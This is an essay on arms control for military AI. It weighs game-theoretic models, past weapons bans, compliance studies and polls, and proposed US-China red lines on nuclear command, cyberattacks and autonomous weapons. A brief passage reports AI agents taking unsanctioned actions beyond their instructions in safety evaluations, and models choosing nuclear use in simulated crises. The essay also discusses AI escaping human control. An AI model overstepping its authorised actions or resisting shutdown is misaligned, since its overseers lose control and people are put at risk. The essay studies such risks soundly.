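A precise limit does not stop a state that intends to exceed it. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s caused disputes by leaving terms such as "naval base" undefined. But it also set a clear limit of 33,000 tons for battle cruisers converted into aircraft carriers, and two American ships, the Lexington and the Saratoga, came out closer to 36,000.

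A shared prohibition could also reduce spending on hedging, the precautions a state takes against a surprise. According to a commentary on China-US Focus, without trust or effective communication, China and the United States each fear falling behind and invest faster in arms and defences.

The assurance game suggests that this saving comes only when a state is fairly confident that its rival will comply. Suppose a defence takes a quarter of a point off the state's score, but before that deduction raises the score from 0 to 1 if the rival deploys alone. The defence is worth having until p, the chance that the rival complies, reaches 75%. It also makes restraint the better choice from p = 25% instead of 50%, because betrayal does less damage. Between 25% and 75%, a sensible state keeps the ban and builds the defence.

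Governments should probably not expect a ban to cut their defence budgets soon. They may also be wrong to resent a rival's precautions, since a state with a margin of safety can trust others at less risk. Jervis notes that around 1960 some American analysts thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. The same could be true of plainly defensive AI measures, such as better jamming of hostile drones, but it would not be true of a stockpile of banned weapons that a state called a precaution.

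Finally, leaders may have an answer to critics at home who say that the rival will build the weapon anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which objected that a one-sided halt to superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A ban that also covered China would meet that objection, but it would not satisfy a critic who expects China to sign and then cheat.

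*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that the rule of law would hold the United States to an agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China ignored it. It adds that past treaties limited what Americans could learn about the controlled weapons, while a less scrupulous adversary went on learning. On this view, d in the example is high for American breaches and low for Chinese ones. If the figures were 50% and 5%, one period of retaliation would restrain Washington, but restraining Beijing would take ten. Dodge and Hochberg also consider it almost impossible to verify limits on AI against a hostile government, so answering them would require at least a working inspection system.

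Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, finds it hard to imagine an American arms control agreement without opposition from a significant faction in Congress. The rival may also demand more if a leader seems eager for a deal. This benefit looks like the least dependable of the four because it requires persuading people who may object to any agreement with that rival.

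### Do states only sign what costs them little?

States keep most of the treaties they sign. By the 1990s, one group of scholars, whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, took this as a sign that treaties need little enforcement. They thought that most breaches came from vague wording, weak administration or events outside a government's control, and that consultation worked better than punishment. Downs and colleagues replied that states might comply only because they choose treaties that are easy to keep.

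They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets have done harm. She attends concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse much less, and in a district that has made no cuts. She hears roughly the same number of mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She hasn't considered that her own orchestras may have switched to easier music.

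Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a tariff agreement, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the cuts get deeper. A threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% cut, and even a threat never to cooperate again can support a cut of only about 37%.

The SALT agreements fit Downs and colleagues' argument well. When the 1972 agreement froze land-based launchers, the United States had none under construction and the Soviet Union could finish those it was building. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers but let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70%, much as both sides had planned. Later agreements, including the one that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe, required more of both sides without strong enforcement. Downs and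 colleagues hesitate to count these against their theory because the Soviet system was disappearing and nobody can say what it would otherwise have done.

Rivals will find it easiest to ban military uses of AI their armed forces do not yet want, such as language models that choose targets unsupervised. If both sides would have held back anyway, the ban spares them almost no strategic cost. Even perfect compliance would then be very little evidence that the same governments could give up drones they already rely on.

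Even so, a red line that requires governments to give up little may prevent accidents and misreadings. Downs and colleagues accept that shallow agreements can be valuable, and give the "Hot Line" as an example. That 1963 agreement set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow without taking weapons away from either. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons could help in a similar way. Two governments that already intend to leave the decision to people might still wonder, in a crisis, whether a sudden alert on the other side came from a machine that could act on its own. If both had accepted the ban and believed each other, they would have less reason to assume the worst. This benefit is hard to demonstrate because an accident that never happened leaves little evidence.

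The assurance game also suggests that a ban can look shallower than it is. What a state would do without an agreement depends on what it expects from its rival. Both states in the example deploy when p is 40%, but neither does when p is 60%. A ban that moves them from deploying to not deploying is deep by Downs and colleagues' definition, because it changes what they do. Yet it needs no punishment, because neither side wants to cheat, and both governments could later say truthfully that they had never wanted the weapon. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument fails if prisoner's dilemmas are much rarer than game theorists assume.

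Promises that demand little can also be hard to obtain. The United States and China would not sign even the non-binding declaration in A Coruña, and according to ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, neither appears willing to give up a technological advantage for the sake of precaution. They may have seen a disadvantage in signing, or simply no benefit.

There is a case for agreeing to prohibit a weapon before armies come to depend on it, while states would lose little by giving it up. But an early agreement may not last if states later have more to lose by keeping to it, as the landmine withdrawals showed.

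### When one side has more to give up

Suppose that the two states in the assurance game no longer have the same scores because one leads in the technology. If both deploy, the leader gets 2 points and the follower gets half a point. The leader now earns 2 by deploying whatever its rival does, so it does better by holding back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the follower will too. The follower needs to be only one-third sure of the leader. Compared with a race, mutual restraint gives the leader 1 extra point and the follower 2.5, so the leader will give up less to secure inspections and would lose less if the agreement collapsed.

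Dodge and Hochberg think AI arms control would benefit China because it is behind in the most advanced models and in the hardware to run them, and would try to speed up while everyone else slowed down. They want the United States to deny its rivals chips, manufacturing tools and skilled people rather than negotiate.

Their argument is much stronger against a limit on development than against a ban on one use. Under a use ban, the United States could still build better models than China. The ban would seriously disadvantage the leading country only if it covered a use where that country's lead mattered most. The country with the best language models may not have the best cheap drones, so it is not obvious which country a ban on autonomous weapons would favour.

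Roussel and colleagues find that in a race to superintelligence, the country that is behind may refuse to stop. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would harm both countries, and each country pauses only if it considers the catastrophe bad enough relative to the value of winning. When the two are almost level, both are strongly tempted to race. A country with a clear lead may pause, because it fears the catastrophe and has a good chance of winning even at a slower pace. The country behind may then race, since taking risks gives it a small chance of overtaking. They call this situation "Subversion".

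The leader pauses in this model because the catastrophe would ruin its own country too. Most battlefield weapons mainly threaten the enemy, so the leader will probably want something in return for banning them. The follower could accept more intrusive inspections, for example, or give up a weapon in which it is ahead. Such a trade may take years to arrange, because the leader can hold out for better terms while its lead lasts, and a follower that expects to catch up also has reason to wait.

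## Did mutual restraint hold with earlier weapons?

Invented scores can illustrate how a ban might work, but only the historical record can show whether enemies have kept one when it mattered. That record is mixed, even between the same two countries. Britain and Germany used poison gas against each other in the First World War but not in the Second. They avoided bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War, but later burned them in air raids.

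### Military value and horror

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), attribute such differences to whether states want a limit and whether they can keep it. How much they want it depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its "horribleness". A weapon is valuable if it works well, reaches targets that nothing else can reach or gives a decisive advantage in battle. It is horrible if it wounds cruelly, kills civilians and soldiers alike, or upsets relations between states, for example by rewarding whoever strikes first. Bullets that leave glass in the body are an easy case for a limit, because X-rays can't find the fragments and the bullets give armies no special advantage.

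Whether states can keep a limit depends on four things:

- Clarity. Both sides need to know what the limit forbids. In wartime, states have generally kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.
- Ability to comply. Governments control their armed forces imperfectly, so a rule that a lost pilot can break by accident is fragile.
- Ability to verify. Each side needs some way to see what the other is doing, through inspections or through its own intelligence.
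- The number of states needed. Two superpowers could settle much of Cold War arms control between themselves, but a weapon that many countries can make requires many of them to agree.

Most of these factors fit the earlier game. Military value corresponds to what a state gains by deploying alone, and horror lowers the score when both deploy. Clarity and verification make breaches easier to notice and false alarms rarer.

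The scheme explains outcomes better than it predicts them. A weapon's military value is hard to measure in advance, and once states have given the weapon up, it is easy to assume it had little.

Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter less than one might expect. States used gas in the First World War despite a binding agreement not to, while the United States and the Soviet Union showed restraint over anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without any formal agreement. Lamberth and Scharre think states hold back mainly because they fear retaliation in kind. A written agreement helps by making clear what each side can expect of the other.

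### Gas, bombers and submarines

In 1899, European governments banned the use of projectiles to spread poison gas, but not other ways of releasing it. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released chlorine from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre consider technically allowed under the ban.

Nobody knew before the war how useful gas would be. The ban probably failed less because of its loose wording than because Germany hoped gas would shift the fighting at the front in its favor. A government that expects a breach to win the war has little reason to worry about retaliation afterwards. French experiments with tear gas grenades earlier in the war may also have encouraged the Germans.

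The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, however an army released it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted it on condition that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it, so in effect they promised only not to use gas first. Britain and Germany both had gas during the Second World War and never used it against each other. Reciprocity would explain this, but so would disappointment with the weapon. By 1939 soldiers had masks, and generals knew that gas had not won the previous war, so neither side gave up much by not using it.

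Restraint in bombing cities also depended on fear of retaliation, and it lasted less than a year. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the British and German air forces at first attacked only military targets, and Hitler spared British cities because he feared that Britain would respond in kind. Germany had shown no such restraint towards Warsaw or Rotterdam, whose defenders could do little to German cities in return. In August 1940, German bombers flew off target and mistakenly hit central London. Britain then bombed Berlin, and Hitler launched the Blitz.

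In terms of the repeated game, this was a false alarm. Nobody in Berlin had decided to bomb central London that night, but the British government had no good way of knowing that. Accepting an explanation from the enemy in the middle of an air war would have taken unusual trust.

The written law on bombing was little help. The Hague Convention of 1907 forbade attacks on "undefended" cities, but its drafters did not foresee how weak air defences would prove against bombers. A city could therefore lose the rule's protection by having a few anti-aircraft guns, even though the guns did little to protect it.

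Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship. Obeying this rule put submarine crews in danger, because a submarine lost its main protection on the surface, where even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten it. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War but eventually gave up.

The rule also restricted Germany more than Britain. Germany needed submarines to attack British trade, while Britain could stop German trade with its surface fleet. Britain therefore gave up little by following the rule, and a British threat to retaliate in kind would have done little to deter Germany. A rule that attack drones must stay in contact with a human operator could have both defects. The radio link may reveal where the operator is, jamming may cut it, and the army with better jammers would suffer less from the rule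 than its enemy.

Lamberth and Scharre point out that the bombing and submarine rules both allowed the weapon in some cases and forbade it in others. Complicated rules can work. The Cold War missile treaties contained many, but those treaties had only two parties and limited what each side built in peacetime, when nobody had to apply the rules in combat.

### Bans that lasted

The ban on blinding lasers has held since 1995. Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms, covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently in combat. It does not limit a laser's power or range, so armies can keep improving lasers for other purposes. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets, by contrast, was based on a physical property. Police forces now use such bullets widely because they are less likely to pass through one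 person and hit another.

A ban that defines a weapon by its purpose can survive changes in technology, but it is hard to check, because two lasers may look alike and differ mainly in what their designers intended. This difficulty has mattered little so far, probably because armies had not come to depend on blinding lasers and had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy. By Downs and colleagues' measure, the ban may well be shallow, since most armies might have done without the weapon anyway.

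States have also agreed in advance not to put nuclear weapons on the seabed or in space, use the environment as a weapon, or build military bases on the moon. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that such early bans are sometimes easier because nobody yet relies on the weapon for defence. Their examples give some support for acting early, but few involved a weapon that generals badly wanted.

Chemical and nuclear weapons make a better test, because nuclear weapons would cause far more suffering but have proved much harder to ban. Chemical weapons are completely banned, with inspections, and Lamberth and Scharre describe the occasional users as pariah states. States with nuclear weapons have agreed only to limit the weapons' numbers, spread and placement. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the difference to how valuable the weapons are to the states that hold them. A nuclear arsenal can deter an invasion,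 which a stock of nerve gas probably can't, so its owners won't give it up. They conclude that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable.

That conclusion fits possession better than use. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even against opponents that had none. Lamberth and Scharre treat this "nuclear taboo" as a rare exception, in which a shared belief that the act is wrong has helped to restrain states where reciprocity could not. They also warn that the taboo may be weakening. The precedent is encouraging for AI in one respect, because states have kept nuclear weapons for decades without using them, and a ban on use would also leave the AI capability in place. But every government understands what a nuclear explosion would mean, whereas a single strike by an autonomous drone would look much like any other strike, so states would be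 more tempted to make an exception.

### Reciprocity in 48 wars

James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied compliance with the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, rather than selecting a few cases that might suit an argument. New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*, which discusses Morrow's later book, describes the method and puts the start of the data at the Boxer Rebellion, in 1899. Morrow divided each war into pairs of enemies, such as the United States and Japan, or the United States and Germany, in the Second World War. For every pair, he rated how well each country complied in nine areas, such as the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians. The ratings allow readers to compare the two sides' conduct, and to see whether pairs in which both countries had ratified a treaty behaved differently from the rest.

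Reciprocity was central to whether restraint held. Lamberth and Scharre summarise the results as showing that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". The reciprocity that sustains a limit can therefore also destroy it, as it did in the bombing of London and Berlin.

Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) found that democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, while ratification made no difference to how nondemocracies behaved. However, reciprocity was stronger when both enemies had ratified. Morrow's *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century* (2014) explains that ratification creates a shared expectation that both sides will follow the rules, and that the threat of retaliation enforces this expectation when self-control fails.

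This partly supports Dodge and Hochberg's argument that China would sign an AI agreement and ignore it. Morrow's evidence suggests that an authoritarian government's signature is a poor guide to its behavior. A signed agreement may still be worth having because it defines what counts as a breach, so the other side can respond more predictably. The agreement would depend much more on that response than on the signature.

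Domestic institutions can keep democracies complying for a while after an enemy has stopped, which Lamberth and Scharre call "stickiness". This may save lives, but it also means a democracy could bear the strategic cost of restraint alone during the period when its rival gains most from cheating.

Compliance was also worse with rules that individual soldiers had more scope to break. A general can't watch every private guarding prisoners. If the pattern holds for AI, a ban on letting software launch nuclear weapons should be easier to keep than a ban on a targeting mode that any drone crew can switch on. Crews under fire would sometimes break the second ban whatever their government wanted, and the enemy would have to decide whether those breaches were government policy.

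Morrow's *Order within Anarchy* reports that violations occur early in wars. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on prolonged retaliation. A state that intends to cheat will probably do so in the opening weeks, when surprise helps most and its enemy has had the least time to respond.

Morrow's data can't establish how much difference the treaties themselves made. The objection by Downs and colleagues applies here too, since the states that ratified together may already have been the most willing to comply. The pairs are not fully independent, since a single German decision could affect how Germany treated many enemies at once. The study covers conduct in wars between states, so it offers little guidance on civil wars or on whether governments secretly build banned weapons in peacetime. Each side in a war also usually holds some of the other's prisoners and learns fairly soon how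 the enemy treats its own captured soldiers, whereas breaches of an AI ban may be much harder to see.

Fear of retaliation probably does not fully explain restraint. The modern laws of war often reject reciprocity. For example, a state must treat prisoners humanely even if its enemy does not. Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* argues that practice still depends on reciprocity in a broader sense, which includes a soldier's wish to be seen as lawful and civilised. An army might keep a limit on AI for the same reason, at least for some time after the enemy had broken it.

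### Do voters change their minds when a rival has the weapon?

Voters partly determine how long a democracy would keep a ban that its enemy had broken. Most people dislike autonomous weapons when nobody mentions a rival. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reported a poll in 28 countries in which 62% of respondents opposed their use and 21% supported it. A campaign against the weapons commissioned the poll, but independent surveys have also found more opponents than supporters.

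In a 2016 survey experiment, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz tested how firm that opposition was. Some respondents answered a plain question about autonomous weapons, while others were first given a reason to want them, such as protecting American troops or the fact that other countries were developing them. Of those asked the plain question, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% favoured them. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, took this to mean that public opposition depends on context and that it was too early to say that the weapons offend the public conscience.

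Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She argued that Horowitz had given respondents arguments for the weapons but none against them, such as the risk that robots would malfunction or kill civilians, and that leading questions bias the answers. She also noted that his convenience sample did not represent the whole country. Horowitz replied that he had told some respondents the weapons were no more effective than other weapons, and that in real life people form their views while hearing politicians' arguments.

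Carpenter is more convincing about what people believe without prompting. Horowitz's approach is more useful for predicting whether a ban would survive, because a government that wanted to leave the ban would certainly mention the rival. But the government's opponents would mention the accidents, and his experiment did not test that.

Later American polls found more support for military AI if rivals were developing it. In August 2018, Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked 2,000 adult internet users whether to develop AI for warfare. 30% said yes, rising to 45% if adversaries were already doing so. Gallup put similar questions to 3,128 adults in the spring of 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that support for developing autonomous weapons rose from 39% to 53%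 if other nations developed them first, while opposition fell from 48% to 32%.

The two increases, of 15 and 14 points, are similar even though the polls were seven years apart. But neither poll was a randomised experiment. Brookings asked both questions in the same poll, and Gallup seems to have done so too, so some people may have changed their answer because the second question suggested that they should. Both polls also asked about developing the weapons, which is a smaller step than using them. ITIF (2026) reports an American poll in which only 21% favoured deploying AI-controlled weapons, while another 49% would research them without deploying them, which is close to how a cautious government might hedge.

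In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 74% of Americans surveyed wanted their government to work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with a United Nations agency to monitor and enforce it. A person can consistently want that treaty and still want the weapons if other countries build them, as a player in an assurance game would.

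Evidence from other countries is less direct. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied what people learned about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive of autonomous weapons overall. The result suggests that a frightening enemy may not be enough to change people's minds. It doesn't contradict the American polls, because an aggressive state doesn't necessarily have autonomous weapons of its own.

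*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and Finland, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. In every country, respondents rated a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention as the least appropriate. But they objected to it less strongly than their stated principles would suggest. On a seven-point scale, Germans' average agreement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control was 6.17, yet they gave the autonomous system an average of 4.15, slightly above the midpoint. The question described it as a defence system, which may have raised its rating.

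People who saw more danger in AI were, unexpectedly, more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest this could be a security dilemma at the individual level, in which people who find AI dangerous and expect adversaries to have it want their own army to have it too. Alternatively, people who regard AI as important may expect both more good and more harm from it. The survey can't separate these explanations, because it included no experiment and questioned each person only once. People who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain. Distrust of China made no clear difference anywhere, even in Taiwan.

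Whether restraint lasts may eventually depend as much on the weapons' accuracy as on rivalry. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with 999 Americans, asked people to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for a counterinsurgency operation. Most disliked the autonomous drone at first, but opinion moved quickly in its favour when it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, found that moral conviction is common among Americans but that some attitudes depend on results, especially the protection of civilians. A government that justifies a ban by saying the weapons are unreliable may therefore lose public support for it as the weapons improve, even if its rival keeps the ban.

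### What carries over to AI

Poison gas came out of the chemical industry, and submarines and bombers used the internal combustion engine. Governments tried to restrict those weapons without restricting chemistry or engines, so AI's general-purpose nature does not rule out a ban on particular uses. Lamberth and Scharre compare a rule of "no AI" in war to a nineteenth-century rule of "no industrialization", which nobody could have kept or defined exactly. They also note that the old limits failed because of how armed forces came to use the weapons, not because states couldn't define a submarine or an aeroplane. An AI rule could fail the same way if, for instance, it depends on operators always having time to approve a strike.

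The civilian origin of AI makes a bigger difference. Navies ordered submarines from a few shipyards, and submarines had little use outside war. Private companies develop most AI for civilian customers, and armies can adapt it. More countries could therefore produce a banned system than could build a fleet in 1914, and more of them would have to accept the ban. American and Soviet agreements were sometimes enough on their own, but an agreement between the United States and China would only be a first step.

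Software also changes much faster than older weapons. Building more missiles than a treaty allowed took time, and satellites could photograph the evidence. But a state could update a drone's software after inspectors leave, and a drone that picks its own targets may look identical to one that doesn't. Reciprocity worked as well as it did in earlier wars partly because breaches, such as the bombing of London, were obvious. If a drone destroys a truck, the survivors may never learn whether a person or a program chose the target.

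Earlier weapons cases are more useful for drafting a red line than for enforcing it. They suggest that complete bans work better than conditional ones, that rules should not endanger those who obey them, and that limits should be set before armies depend on a weapon. Some military uses of AI are already past that stage.

Weapons diplomacy has also usually been slow. Lamberth and Scharre note that leading military powers met to discuss arms control in 18 different years between 1868 and 1938, which they cite to show how much patience even modest results require.

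## Which military uses of AI might rivals agree to ban, and in what words?

Some proposed red lines would require armies to give up tools they already use, while others would ban only things they don't want to do. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a short appeal from September 2025, left the exact lines to governments, but its organisers published examples of both kinds. One would forbid governments to delegate nuclear launch authority, or critical command decisions, to AI. Another would forbid weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability.

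Other examples on the list matter to armies less directly: the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, AI that copies or greatly improves itself without permission, and AI that people can't shut down immediately if they lose control of it. The rest, on mass surveillance and AI that poses as a human, are mainly civilian.

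Governments would have to decide which military uses of AI to address first. The Brookings researcher Melanie Sisson argues in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that they can't simply rank the uses by risk, because nobody has an accepted way to estimate how likely an AI-powered military crisis is. They could instead start with the technologies closest to deployment, or with those that could go wrong in the most foreseeable ways. They could also start with the gravest consequences, which would mean nuclear weapons.

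### Leaving nuclear decisions to people

The United States and China have accepted in principle that no AI should decide to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 their leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). CNAS (2026) urged President Trump to reaffirm that commitment and let working-level experts discuss AI in nuclear operations.

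Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, also wants both leaders to repeat the promise. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2026) argues that it protects the leaders' own authority, because it is meant to stop other people, as well as machines, from making unauthorised decisions.

A state gives up little by promising this, unless it wants an automatic response if an attack kills its leaders. It would give up much more if the promise covered all the software around the decision. Depp and Scharre (2024) argue that well-designed AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making a state's ability to retaliate more resilient. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Tsinghua University researcher Sun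 Chenghao calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic. He proposes that both sides break their nuclear systems down into steps, identify the risks at each and look for lines they could both accept.

Those lines are hard to draw because a machine can influence a decision without making it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive a list of options drawn up by an algorithm. A president who picks from the list makes the decision, but the software has determined which options were left out. Jiang cites a King's College London study in which advanced AI models tended to choose nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The simulations are weak evidence of how officers would use such a model, but they give reason to worry about its advice as well as the launch itself.

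*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavski, 2025) suggests red lines for how much AI, and what kind, states may use in nuclear systems. For example, two states might agree to let AI flag a possible missile launch but require people to confirm it from the original sensor data. Both might be reluctant, though, to describe their warning systems in enough detail to write that rule.

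Jiang also proposes banning nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. The United States and China would first keep such systems out of disputed areas, including the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, and later seek a worldwide treaty. Russia would probably object, because it has spent years developing Poseidon, an uncrewed torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead.

### Sisson's and Jiang's proposals on cyberattacks

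Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026, shortly before President Xi visited Washington. In it, Sisson and Jiang give American and Chinese perspectives. Both belong to an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed their ideas, but such talks can matter. According to Brookings (2025), the dialogue's members found that they agreed on human control of nuclear launches before Biden and Xi endorsed the principle.

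Sisson would let only a human start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* explains that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country under attack might have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the attack.

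Jiang's longer list includes explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that a strange operation was an accident or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023.

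In his May paper, Jiang suggested more broadly that neither side attack AI systems inside the other's nuclear command network at all. In a reply to Sisson's earlier paper, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, proposed a pledge not to use AI to interfere with those networks.

These proposals sound alike but forbid different things. Suppose an American general, in a crisis, orders a team to break into a Chinese missile command network with the help of AI. Sisson's rule allows this because a person gave the order. Kahl's forbids it because the team used AI. Jiang's May proposal would forbid it if the team attacked an AI system inside the network, even without using AI to do so.

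The difference matters most to the United States. Jiang says it has long pursued a "left-of-launch" strategy of disabling enemy missiles before they fire, partly through cyberattacks on command systems. The United States could keep that strategy under Sisson's rule but would lose much of it under Jiang's broader proposal. American planners would probably object to Jiang's proposal, and Chinese planners might see little point in Sisson's because it would leave the strategy intact.

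Still, both countries have reason to fear a machine that attacks command systems without orders. A state that suddenly loses contact with its missiles may suspect that a nuclear strike is coming and feel pressure to fire while it can. A rule like Sisson's would remove one source of false alarms while giving up little, because an attack this serious takes planning, which leaves time for a commander to approve it.

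It's hard to say which computers the rule would protect. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Jiang wants both sides to explore how to avoid the parts that nuclear and ordinary systems share, but a list of protected networks could also show an enemy what to attack. Sun, writing about missiles, bombers and satellites, thinks separating nuclear from conventional systems is often technically infeasible.

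A red line around civilian infrastructure has a similar problem, since the same power station may supply a hospital and an air base. Jiang's named sectors are clearer than Sisson's "strategically important infrastructure", though a government could still dispute whether an army's fuel depot belongs to the energy sector. AI agents have already exceeded their instructions in tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs. Those agents acted against real systems and people, and an agent built for attack could do more damage.

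### Weapons that target people

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and any whose effects their users can't adequately predict. It would restrict the rest. Armies could use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, only away from civilians, and only for a limited time and over a limited area. Someone would have to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off. Mother Jones reports that before talks in Geneva in 2026, the organisation called on governments to draft binding rules within a year.

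One practical reason to treat people and objects differently is that a tank is nearly always a legitimate target in war, but a soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender, and many fighters wear no uniform. Software that recognises a human shape can't reliably judge any of this.

An army that accepted the ban would give up drones that hunt infantry on their own after jamming cuts the link to their operators. It could still send autonomous drones against vehicles, even though most vehicles have people in them. Allowing these attacks makes the ban easier to accept but weakens the protection it offers.

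Arms-producing countries, including the United States, Israel and Russia, opposed the quick adoption of binding rules. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and said that countries that had them would be protected, according to Dnes.bg's *Настъпват роботите-убийци*.

Rivals have less of a common interest here than in nuclear command, since a drone that hunts soldiers mostly threatens the other side's soldiers. They may still want to keep such weapons from spreading. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, warns that criminals and individuals could buy or even build them. A ban between states would not stop gangs from building their own, but it could limit the number of factories making weapons that gangs might buy.

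### Operations nobody ordered and systems nobody can stop

A broader red line would prohibit AI from starting a major military operation. Sun suggests extending the nuclear principle to other strategic systems, though he leaves their definition to further discussion. Kahl's version covers peacetime encounters, such as one navy shadowing another, and would require a person to authorise any use of weapons.

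Few people would defend letting software start a war. Objections are likely to be about defence, because a ship's captain may want a system that responds to a missile before anyone could approve the response. Kahl's version would still stop a patrol ship from relying fully on that system, but a government may accept some extra danger in peacetime to avoid a war neither side wanted.

The last candidate is AI that escapes human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records Xi's warning in 2026 that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rivals probably share an interest in preventing this more fully than any other on the list, since an escaped system might harm its owner first.

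The Global Call's example about shutting systems down would restrict ordinary weapons, because some drones now fly without a radio link and their owners could not switch them off.

This line would also limit what AI systems can do, and governments have less practice with such rules. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, none of them home to a developer of the most advanced AI. They found that prohibitions there address what someone does with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Washington and Beijing might resist for other reasons. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and China argues that safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers.

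### What counts as human control?

Most of these proposals rely on people staying in control, a condition that governments can interpret differently. Jiang warned that the United States and China could both promise "meaningful human control" and then use the phrase to justify different levels of autonomy.

Their present policies leave plenty of room for this. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that "appropriate" remains ambiguous, especially where jamming is heavy. China's defence ministry wants all relevant weapon systems under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

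Suppose an American officer sends a drone to search a valley and destroy any tank it finds, while a Chinese operator approves each target but has only two seconds to decide. Under a rule requiring human control, each government could sincerely say that its own system complies and the other's does not.

Specialists distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve an action, from one "on the loop", who watches and can step in. Sun would accept either for nuclear command. A US-backed declaration recommends humans "in the loop" for all nuclear decision-making, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. Taken literally, Sun's wording would let a machine proceed unless someone stopped it, while the declaration's wording calls for human approval first. Sun also warns that in many systems humans only give formal approval and have little real opportunity to intervene.

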